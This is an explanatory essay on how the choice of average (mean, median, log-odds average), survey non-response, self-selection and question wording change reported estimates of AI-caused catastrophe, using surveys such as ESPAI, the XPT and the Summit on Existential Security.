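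| Spread | Who is present | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Everyone | 7.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | All but the top 5% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 4 | Everyone | 18.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | All but the top 5% | 14.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

With the narrower spread, the mean now falls the most, by a third, while the log-odds average falls by about a fifth and the median by an eighth. The missing 5% of people contributed 37% of the sum of everyone's probabilities. In the earlier example, the 36% of people with estimates below 1% contributed only 2%.

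When the spread is 4, the mean still falls furthest in percentage points, but the log-odds average falls furthest as a ratio, by 35% against 22% for the mean. Many people in that population have high estimates, so removing a few of them lowers the mean by a relatively small proportion. The log-odds average falls by a larger proportion because the people removed have log-odds far above everyone else's. An estimate of 99.9% raises that average considerably more than an estimate of 99% does, but the two have almost the same effect on the mean.

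The mean can also change by a much larger factor when high estimates are missing than when low ones are. Removing the lowest 5% of estimates can raise the mean by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Removing the highest 5% can lower it by at most five percentage points, but there is no limit to the factor by which it can fall. Suppose nineteen people estimate 0.1% and one estimates 90%. Removing the 90% estimate lowers the mean from 4.6% to 0.1%, a factor of 46. The log-odds average falls from 0.16% to 0.1%, and the median stays at 0.1%.

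The loss of high estimates has come up in arguments about the XPT. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, began with the claim that superforecasters' low estimates should make everyone less worried about AI. Some commenters replied that the experts were a selected group, noting that 42% of the domain experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to meetups of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Another commenter allowed that perhaps only people with estimates above 1% bother to become AI safety researchers, but argued that forecasters with such estimates may already have moved into AI safety, so the remaining general forecasters would have lower estimates than forecasters as a whole once did.

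If forecasters with high estimates of AI risk left forecasting to change careers, the median of those who remained would be lower. When a share r of the original group is missing, all from the top, the observed median is the original group's (1 − r)/2 quantile. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Suppose the forecasters' original median was also 3%, with estimates normally distributed in log-odds. To bring the median down to 0.38%, about 40% of them would have to have left if the standard deviation was 4, or 70% if it was 2. It seems unlikely that so many good forecasters changed careers over this one question. Fewer departures could still explain part of the gap, especially if low estimates are also missing from the experts.

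### One population that splits in two

Suppose that, in the population from the worked example, everyone with an estimate above 10% joins the field of AI safety and everyone with an estimate below 10% stays out. A researcher then surveys everyone in both groups.

| | Below 10% (80% of people) | Above 10% (20% of people) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2% | 27.8% | 12 |
| Median | 1.2% | 21.1% | 17 |
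| Log-odds average | 1.0% | 25.3% | 25 |

The groups differ through sorting alone, as nobody has changed their mind, learned anything or come under pressure from colleagues. The ratio between the groups is twice as large by log-odds averages as by means, because sorting takes high estimates from one group and low estimates from the other, and the log-odds average responds strongly to both. In percentage points, however, the gap is largest by means, at 25.5 points, compared with 24.3 by log-odds averages and 19.9 by medians.

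Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues deliberately divided people in this way for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In the spring of 2023 they recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, whom staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism community had suggested. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median was 0.10% at the start and the concerned group's was 25%, a ratio of 250. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

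A single bell curve can produce a ratio of 250 between the two groups' medians if a recruiter takes people from both ends and leaves out the middle. In the worked population, 0.10% is the median of the lowest 13% of people, and 25% is the median of the highest 16%. We therefore can't tell from the ratio how divided the wider population is. Recruiting people who disagreed strongly still made sense for the study, which aimed to find out why people disagree.

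The two groups were much closer when asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. In a separate panel that answered in May and June 2026, superforecasters were more worried than experts on one question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the superforecasters' median was 70% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the experts' median was 62%.

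Sorting people by one belief would produce this pattern, because it opens a wide gap on that belief and narrower gaps on loosely related ones. A real disagreement about extinction in particular would produce it too. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their groups differed over how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill every human and over how long it would take AI to far surpass people. The medians don't show how much of the gap comes from these disagreements and how much from recruitment.

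### Extremising a selected sample

An analyst could also easily mistake the effect of extremising an average for a successful correction for selection. With everyone below 1% missing, the worked population's log-odds average is 6.2%. Extremising it by a factor of 1.5 gives 1.7%, which is close to the full population's 2.0%.

Extremising works here by accident. Gradual selection adds a constant to the log-odds, so subtracting that constant undoes it. Extremising multiplies the log-odds instead, so the size of the adjustment depends on how far the average is from 50% rather than on who is missing.

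| Full population's log-odds average | Selection | Observed | Extremised by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | Everyone below 1% missing | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| 2.0% | Everyone below 10% missing | 25.3% | 16.5% |
| 2.0% | Everyone below 50% missing | 68.1% | 75.7% |
| 0.1% | Gradual, k = 0.25 | 0.27% | 0.014% |

In the second row, extremising removes only part of the bias. In the third row, it makes the bias worse, because selection has already raised the average above 50% and extremising pushes it higher. In the last row, it overshoots, and an average that was 2.7 times too high becomes seven times too low.

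Some real samples have means near 50%, where extremising has little effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before the Harvard talk on AI and existential risk, the audience's mean for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. It attributes the large difference from ESPAI's 16.2% partly to self-selection. Extremising 50.5% by a factor of 1.5 gives 50.8%, so any bias caused by self-selection would remain.

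Even below 50%, whether extremising raises or lowers the average depends on the starting point the analyst chooses. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, extremise the mean by moving it away from the prior, the estimate people would have made before seeing any evidence of their own. They prove that this improves the mean's guaranteed accuracy when the experts' information overlaps in a suitable way, and the factor they recommend approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Suppose the prior for catastrophe is 1%. With everyone below 1% missing, the worked population's mean is 11.2% instead of 7.3%, and extremising raises it further to 1% + 1.73 × 10.2%, or about 19%. The guarantee assumes that the experts' forecasts correctly reflect what they know, and it does not cover the error that arises when people with low forecasts are missing.

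## How wrong can each average be when most people do not reply?

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Nobody knows what the other 15,681 would have said. For each pattern of selection so far, we assumed something about them. We can also work out what the answers establish without any such assumption, and then how much each argument about the non-respondents adds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later wave from 2024, but the dispute over the method has mostly been about the 2023 survey.

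### Limits that need no assumptions

The economist Charles Manski began the formal analysis of such problems in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The method is to fill in every missing answer with the lowest possible value, then with the highest, and see how far the result moves. As before, M is the population's mean and M′ the mean of the people who answered. If r is the response rate, then

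r·M′ ≤ M ≤ r·M′ + (1 − r).

ESPAI's general extinction question went to a random 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents, so we can use their mean of 16.2% as an estimate for all respondents. With a 15% response rate, the mean for everyone invited could be as low as 0.15 × 16.2%, or 2.4%, if all the nonrespondents would have answered 0%, and as high as 2.4% + 85%, or about 87%, if they would all have answered 100%.

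The mean reaches its lower limit of 2.4% only if all 15,681 non-respondents think the chance is exactly zero, and its upper limit of 87% only if all of them are certain of catastrophe. Neither is plausible, but the calculation doesn't make the middle of the range more likely than the ends. The limits show what *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls "what the data, and only the data, say". Anyone who quotes 16.2% as the mean of the whole field assumes that the non-respondents would have given the same mean.

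The lower limit can still be informative. Among respondents asked the general question, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. Even if every non-respondent would have answered zero, 7% of everyone contacted, or about 1,300 researchers, would still put it that high. So the claim that hardly anyone in the field takes the danger seriously is wrong.

A larger survey with the same response rate would barely narrow the range. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose that pollsters report a margin that includes non-response. For a percentage such as the share of researchers at 10% or more, it is

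½ × √(r²/N + (1 − r)²),

where N is the number of people who answered. With r = 0.15 and N = 1,321, this gives 42.5 percentage points. The usual standard error, which ignores non-response, is 1.4 points. Increasing N tenfold would shrink the first term under the root, but nearly all of the margin comes from the second.

If fewer than half of the people reply, the non-respondents are a majority, and the true median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the response rate r is above a half, the true median lies between the 1 − 1/(2r) and 1/(2r) quantiles of the observed answers. The table holds ESPAI's observed mean fixed and varies the response rate.

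| Response rate | Limits for the mean | Limits for the median |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.4% to 87% | 0% to 100% |
| 60% | 9.7% to 50% | observed 17th to 83rd percentile |
| 90% | 14.6% to 25% | observed 44th to 56th percentile |
| 99% | 16.0% to 17% | observed 49th to 51st percentile |

If even one person doesn't reply, the log-odds average for the full group could be anything, because that person's log-odds could be arbitrarily low or high. Capping the missing estimates still leaves a wide range. Suppose, for illustration, that the respondents' log-odds average is 3% and nobody's estimate is below one in a million or above 99.9999%. If 15% reply, the full average could be anything from about 1 in 200,000 to 99.999%.

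The statistician William Cochran applied worst-case ranges to surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned them as too conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a more useful approach, which is to start from the worst case, add assumptions one at a time and report how much each narrows the range. This approach suits the argument over ESPAI's response rate well, since each side is in effect proposing an assumption.

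### The case that unconcerned researchers stay away

When Grace (2024) posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the many AI researchers who aren't very concerned about the risks may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did. The commenter also said that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and suggested inviting fewer people and paying them more. Grace replied that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

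Thomas Dietterich's refusal, mentioned earlier, is the best-documented example of what the commenter feared. Scientific American reports that Dietterich also objected to some questions that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built. Not every researcher expects that, and Dietterich thought almost any answers to those questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. Someone who refuses for such reasons probably has a lower estimate than the average respondent, though Dietterich didn't give an estimate.

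A low response rate alone doesn't show which way the result is biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers could have high or low estimates of catastrophe. A 15% response rate is not unusual, though that doesn't make it adequate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 163 of 826 invited experts, or 20%, completed the survey.

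Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked the commenter how large the bias would have to be. In Christiano's example, 40% of respondents put at least 10% on a catastrophe. If people that concerned were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano found a threefold difference implausibly large for a survey advertised as being about progress in AI. The biggest differences in response rates between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. If response rates differed that much by opinion, the true share would be perhaps 30%, or 50% if concerned people were less likely to reply.

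The next table applies Christiano's two ratios to ESPAI's general extinction question, where 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. For the mean, it assumes that people below 10% averaged 2% or 3%. For the log-odds average, it assumes that people at 10% or more averaged 25% and the rest averaged between 0.01% and 1%.

| How much likelier people at 10% or more were to reply | True share at 10% or more | True mean | True median | Log-odds average, odds too high by |
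|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 47% | 16.2% | 5% | no error |
| 1.5 times | 37% | about 13% | observed 42nd percentile | a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 3 times | 23% | about 9% | observed 34th percentile | a factor of 2.3 to 7.1 |

An assumption about response ratios narrows the possibilities far more than a larger sample would. Even with threefold selection, it puts the mean at about 9%, well above the lower limit of 2.4% without assumptions. It also limits the log-odds average, which otherwise has no limit, because it rules out non-respondents whose estimates no respondent shares. This limit is still loose because ESPAI's answers of 0% and 1% don't show how low people's estimates really are. As a result, the possible error in the bottom row varies threefold.

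Even a small difference in who replies can change the median. If nobody was more than x times as likely to reply as anybody else, the true median lies between the observed 1/(1 + x) and x/(1 + x) quantiles. For x = 3 these are the 25th and 75th percentiles, which for the general extinction question are about 1% and 20%. On the five-outcome question about machine intelligence, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 42.2% gave less. If the first group was 1.37 times as likely to reply as the second (57.8 divided by 42.2), the true median is below 5%. Christiano considered larger differences than that ordinary. If the second group was instead slightly more likely to reply, the median would not rise above 5%, since only 38% of respondents gave 10% or more.

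### What AI Impacts replies

In October 2025, AI Impacts explained why it thought concerned researchers had not inflated the answers much. It had written individually to every author it could find, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and offered $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. In a pilot by Grace and colleagues, payment substantially raised the response rate. Payment gives people a reason to reply that has little to do with their opinion of AI risk, though it may attract junior researchers more than well-paid ones.

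Recipients could still guess the subject from the organisers' names or from links to earlier surveys. AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on response rates, although it varied other parts of the invitation at the same time and doesn't regard this as a careful experiment. It also points out that in 2016, when it was much less well known, the survey had a somewhat higher response rate and the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes.

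These precautions make strong selection by opinion less likely, whichever average one uses, but they don't measure how much selection remains. AI Impacts reports several figures that might, though they limit the possible error in the mean, median and log-odds average to very different degrees.

About 5% of the people who answered any question dropped out before the end. Suppose, as AI Impacts does, that they were the least concerned 5%. Of every 1,000 people who started, 950 remain, and the original median person, who was 500th from the bottom, is now 450th, at roughly the 47.5th percentile of the observed answers. This applies to the five-outcome question, which respondents couldn't skip. For the extinction questions, suppose that the least concerned 5% of the remaining people also skipped. About 902 answers are left, and the original median is now about the 402nd, close to the 45th percentile.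 The answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to two other groups that AI Impacts mentions. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which implies about 490 people, given 2,778 respondents. The 2024 survey also included a link where people could explain why they weren't taking part. Only 12 did, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions. One didn't want to encourage advocacy for slowing AI, and the other didn't want long-term risks to draw attention from "systemic problems". AI Impacts takes this as a hint that roughly a tenth of non-respondents might refuse for such reasons, but doubts that the share is that high.

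In each case, the table assumes that one group of nonrespondents would all have given the lowest answers and that the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents. The last column starts from an illustrative log-odds average of 3% and assumes that the first group would have answered one in a million.

| Missing people | True median | True mean | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least concerned tenth of those who started | observed 45th percentile | at least 14.6% | 1.1% |
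| The 15% who looked at the questions and left | observed 41st percentile | at least 13.8% | 0.65% |
| A tenth of all non-respondents | observed 45th percentile | at least 14.8% | 1.3% |

The reassurance holds well for the mean, which can't fall by more than the missing share and so stays near 14% or 15% in every row. It mostly holds for the median, but only narrowly in the middle row, where the 41st percentile on the five-outcome question is just below 5%. It fails for the log-odds average, which the same small groups cut by more than half. If the missing people's estimates were one in a trillion instead, the log-odds average in the first row would be 0.3%. The AI Impacts defence therefore can't be used for a log-odds average, which AI Impacts had no need to defend because it reports medians and means.

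AI Impacts also argues from the completion rate that if many researchers had disliked questions about extinction enough to refuse the survey, more of those who encountered the questions without warning would have quit. This argument has some merit, but the $50 payment complicates it, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on the survey has a reason to finish that someone deciding whether to begin lacks. Completing the survey also needn't mean approving of it, since Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it.

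**Interest in the subject.** Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the option that described the subject as a particular interest. AI Impacts uses this as a rough ceiling on the share who belong to the AI safety community, whose members probably do reply more often. Suppose that all of these people should be excluded and that they gave the highest 10.3% of answers. Without them, the median is the observed 45th percentile, which is still 5%. The ceiling limits the error in the mean far less. The top twentieth of respondents could have answered up to 100% and the next twentieth up to 70%, so removing them could take the mean from 16.2% to about 8%. The real fall would be much smaller, since people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of only 9% on the extinction questions.

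The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the matter. AI Impacts considers this strong evidence that the 5% doesn't come from people replying out of concern, because someone who has at most chatted about a topic a few times is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey for that reason. The argument does show that enthusiasts aren't responsible for the median, but it doesn't extend to the mean. A group with a median of 5% can have a mean anywhere from 2.5% (half at zero and half at 5%) to 52.5% (half at 5% and half at 100%). Grace and colleagues give only medians for the extinction questions by amount of thought, though the means could be calculated from the public anonymised answers. The shares they publish for the five-outcome question can't be used instead, because they conflict with the published median. One table has 71% of the people who had thought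 more giving extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, while another puts the same group's median at 5%.

The comparison also covers only people who replied. It leaves out researchers who had thought little about the topic, found it silly and deleted the email, as well as people like Dietterich, who have thought about it and reject the way the survey presents it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, offers some evidence on how common such informed sceptics are. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One of these ideas is "instrumental convergence", the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Participants who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation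 of −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. It is just as possible that people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it. The correlation between knowing the literature and agreement is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in agreement. About nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, and if well-read sceptics were among them, the survey would have made scepticism look more like ignorance than it is. Participants rated their agreement on five-point scales, so their answers can't replace the missing probabilities.

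Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry replied at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69% and people in Asia at 84%. Correcting for region might even raise the averages, since respondents whose first degree was from Asia gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction. These results are evidence against a large demographic bias, at least in the median. They can't show whether, among industry researchers in one country, worried people were more likely to reply than unworried people.

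### A survey without probabilities

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, led from University College London, that had no probability questions. In the summer of 2024 the team emailed 99,516 authors of AI preprints, offering no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

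O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. It does correct the impression that extinction is most researchers' main concern, but it doesn't contradict a median estimate of 5%, because the question measures what researchers worry about rather than how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% may worry most about misinformation because it is already happening, while another who puts it at 0.5% may name extinction because nothing could be worse. When ESPAI asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other item, yet their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%.

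The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group, 4.0%, worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. The "advanced AI" category held 2.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Adding these to the 3% for existential risk gives at most about 10%, since one answer could fall into several categories.

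AI Impacts contrasts ESPAI's 15% response rate with the UCL survey's 4%, but the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% includes only the people whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. Counting completed surveys, the rates are about 14% for ESPAI and 5.3% for the UCL survey. Of the people who began each survey, 95% finished ESPAI and 70% finished the UCL survey. In the UCL survey, 3% of respondents worried most about existential risk, but by the worst-case method the true share of researchers is somewhere between 0.1% and 96%. Anyone who dismisses ESPAI's 5% because of its response rate should doubt this 3% at least as much, and O'Donovan and colleagues do expect some self-selection.

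### People who decline to give a number

Another reason O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask for probabilities is that they thought such questions hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before answering. Researchers who hold such views may have no catastrophe estimate to report, so their non-response is a different kind of missing data from that of a colleague who thinks the probability is 0.1% but is too busy to reply.

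The worst-case limits assume that each missing person has an estimate between 0% and 100%, but someone who rejects the question may not have one. An analyst can either describe only the people who have estimates and report separately how many don't, or allow each refuser any value from 0% to 100%. The second method can leave the averages uncertain even when everyone replies. Suppose all of 100 researchers reply, but 20 decline to give a number and the other 80 have a mean of 10%. The mean for all 100 could then be anywhere from 8% to 28%, and the median anywhere from the 37.5th to the 62.5th percentile of the 80 answers. The log-odds average again has no limits.

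Filling in a number for people who refused to give one is risky. Counting them as zeros turns "this can't be estimated" into "this can't happen", which is a far stronger claim. Leaving them out treats them as if they agreed with the average respondent.

A questionnaire's design can also hide refusals. Respondents to ESPAI couldn't skip the five-outcome question, so people who objected to dividing 100% among the long-run effects of a machine they didn't expect to exist had to quit the survey or make up an answer. The question's published answer rate of 100% is therefore weak evidence of how many respondents had an estimate in mind.

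AI Impacts answers the general objection by saying that policy rests on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and that many relatively well-informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess. That is a good reason for a government to want a probability, but it doesn't show that every researcher has one, or that a number given under mild pressure means what it appears to mean.

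Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, suspected that many people wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". If so, the data already include some refusals, at the value where they affect the median most. On the five-outcome question, about 20% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%. Excluding all of them as refusals would leave 42% of the original respondents below 5% and 38% at 10% or above. The median would drop below 5%, while the mean would rise from 9% to about 10%.

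## How does the choice of average change comparisons between surveys?

People who lead work on AI safety give higher catastrophe estimates than AI researchers in general, and AI experts give higher estimates than superforecasters. The size of these gaps depends on which average is used, and often also on differences between the survey questions.

### AI safety leaders and AI researchers

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 published answers have a median of 25% and a mean of 34.1%. The middle half of the answers range from 14% to 50%, and the full range is 5% to 95%. The lowest answer equals the median in ESPAI.

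On ESPAI's general question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The Summit's median was 5 times ESPAI's, but its mean was only 2.1 times as high. This is partly because a minority of very worried researchers raised ESPAI's mean. Also, since no average can exceed 100%, another survey's mean could be at most 6.2 times ESPAI's, while its median could be up to 20 times as high.

The published percentiles are enough to approximate the log-odds averages. For ESPAI, the quartiles come from Grace and colleagues and the outer percentiles from Kauk. The calculation assigns each group of respondents a typical value for its range.

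| Share of ESPAI respondents | Range of answers | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | see below |
| 20% | up to 1% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 1% to 5% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 5% to 10% | 5% |
| 22% | 10% to 20% | 14% |
| 20% | 20% to 70% | 43% |
| 5% | 70% to 100% | 90% |

These values imply a mean of 17%, close to the actual mean of 16.2%, so they are reasonable for the upper part of the distribution. The lower part is less certain, because at least 5% of respondents answered zero and the share could be larger. The same method gives a log-odds average of about 31% for the Summit, where no one answered zero.

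| | ESPAI, 2023 | Summit, 2026 | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.2% | 34.1% | 18 | 2.1 |
| Median | 5% | 25% | 20 | 5 |
| Log-odds average, zeros dropped | about 7% | about 31% | 24 | 4 |
| Log-odds average, zeros as 1 in a million | about 4% | about 31% | 27 | 7 |
| Log-odds average, zeros as 1 in a trillion | about 2% | about 31% | 29 | 14 |

The ratio between the surveys' log-odds averages ranges from 4 to 14, depending on how an analyst treats 5% of ESPAI respondents, so it can be smaller or larger than the ratio between the medians. The averages agree much more closely on the gap between surveys in percentage points, which ranges from 18 to 29.

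### Who was at the Summit

The organisers chose whom to invite and published only the answers of respondents who consented. They warn that the first filter probably tilted the sample towards people who already think these risks deserve dedicated work. The second filter could push the published estimates up or down. A researcher who had filled in an earlier anonymous survey recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to outcomes that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%. If people like that withheld consent, the published answers are missing some high estimates.

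One online commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular circle, given them memos by its central members to read, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people concerned about it, but thought the memos had less influence because many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading them.

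A second critic listed five schools of thought outside that circle, including academic machine learning, the campaign to pause AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group known for very high estimates. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The second critic cared more about whether the strongest opponents of the consensus in each school were invited, and also doubted that everyone at such a large gathering counts as a leader.

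The absent schools don't all lean the same way, so the effect on the averages depends on who is missing. If the organisers had heard from ten more people, all at 90%, the mean would have risen from 34% to 42% and the log-odds average from 31% to 41%. Ten more people at 1% would have lowered the mean to 29% and the log-odds average to 21%. In both cases the median would have moved five places along the sorted list of answers, which might have changed it by a few percentage points or not at all.

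Selection could account for much of the gap between the Summit and ESPAI. If about 58% of ESPAI's respondents gave at least 5% on the general question, as they did on the five-outcome question, removing everyone below 5% would raise ESPAI's mean to about 27% and its median to between 10% and 20%. The Summit's mean would then be only 1.3 times ESPAI's, and its median 1.3 to 2.5 times ESPAI's. AI safety leaders may simply be the more worried part of the research community. The averages alone don't prove this, but they give little reason to think otherwise.

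### Different questions

The Summit's question had a deadline, but ESPAI's general question did not. ESPAI's version with a 100-year limit is a closer match. Its median is also 5%, but its mean is 14.4%, so using it leaves the ratio of medians at 5 and raises the ratio of means from 2.1 to 2.4.

ESPAI also asked only about disasters caused by AI, while the Summit's question covered any cause. One attendee attributed most of their estimate to the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. If every attendee had assigned two-thirds of their total to AI, the Summit's AI-only mean would be about 23% and its median about 17%, which are 1.6 and 3.3 times the figures for ESPAI's 100-year question. Attendees who work mainly on AI may well assign it a larger share.

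"Disempowerment" is also open to interpretation. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another said that a future shaped by considered human preferences wouldn't count as disempowerment, even if no present-day humans were left. Quoting the Summit's 25% as a chance of extinction changes the outcome being estimated, and no choice of average can correct for that.

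The XPT offers a better measure of how much the choice of outcome affects estimates, because the same people answered both questions. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humans by the same date, Hadshar gives medians of 2.13% and 12%. The broader outcome raised the superforecasters' median 5.6-fold and the experts' 4-fold. Those changes are not much smaller than the 8-fold gap between the groups on extinction.

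A condition in the question can have an effect of the same size. In May and June 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. They answered once assuming slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming rapid progress, where AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

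| Median expert, AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% is closer in outcome to the XPT's 12% than to the XPT experts' 3%. The 3% is for extinction, a far rarer outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity, and it doesn't assume rapid progress, so comparing it with the 10% could make it look as if experts' concern had more than tripled since 2022. Both of LEAP's figures for 2100 are below 12%, which if anything suggests less concern, though the two panels contain different experts.

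Even that comparison is between an unconditional estimate and conditional ones. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, a person whose estimates matched both medians and who gave rapid progress a 30% chance would have an overall estimate of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. The group's medians can't be combined this way to get its overall median, because people differ in how likely they think rapid progress is, and those who expect it may also think it most dangerous.

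### Specialists in 2020 and 2021

Two earlier surveys of AI safety specialists show how much a published average can vary within almost the same community. In May 2021 a MIRI researcher sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, including some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) replied. For the first question, they estimated the chance that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity does too little technical safety research. For the second, they estimated the chance of the same outcome because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

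That outcome covers more than extinction. One respondent found it confusing because it could mean either the destruction of the world or a very good future that might have been much better, and tried to give an answer between the two. The 2021 figures therefore can't show whether specialists had become more or less worried by the time of the Summit.

In 2020, 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Their question included deliberate misuse of AI, so if anything it should have drawn higher answers than the 2021 question about AI systems not doing what people intended. But the 2021 median was 3 times as high, and the mean was 1.7 times as high.

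The make-up of the samples is one likely reason. MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, but 1 of 43 in 2020. The five had a mean of 80% on the second question, and leaving them out lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, which closes less than a third of the gap. The 2020 survey also reached more small organisations and people whose main subject wasn't AI. The format may explain some of the rest. In 2020 respondents picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal. In 2021 they wrote in a number.

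In the 2021 survey, the gap between respondents from MIRI and OpenAI was larger by means than by medians, unlike most of the gaps so far, though both groups were tiny. On the second question, MIRI's respondents had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%, and OpenAI's had a mean of about 21% and a median of 26%. MIRI's figure was 3.9 times OpenAI's by means and 2.7 times by medians. OpenAI's mean was below its median, which happens when a few low answers lie further from the middle than the high ones do.

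### Free answers and bins

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. The survey used ESPAI's general question almost word for word, but respondents chose from seven ranges, or bins. Both speakers at the event wrote the paper. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for 13 minutes about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes. The organisers had advertised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. Of about 180 people who came, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the main analysis covers the 89 who answered both times. Nearly half of these 89 said they already knew the arguments very well or at expert level.

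The organisers also told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". ESPAI's question had no such condition, and the paper acknowledges that this assumption may have raised the answers.

The bins were under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%, and the analysis counts each answer as the midpoint of its bin. Before the talk, the mean was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% bin. To see how much the format matters, suppose ESPAI's respondents had the same opinions but answered in these bins, with 42% of them below 5%. Every estimate below 5% would become 2.5%, and the median answer of 5%, which is at the bottom of the second bin, would become 12.5%.

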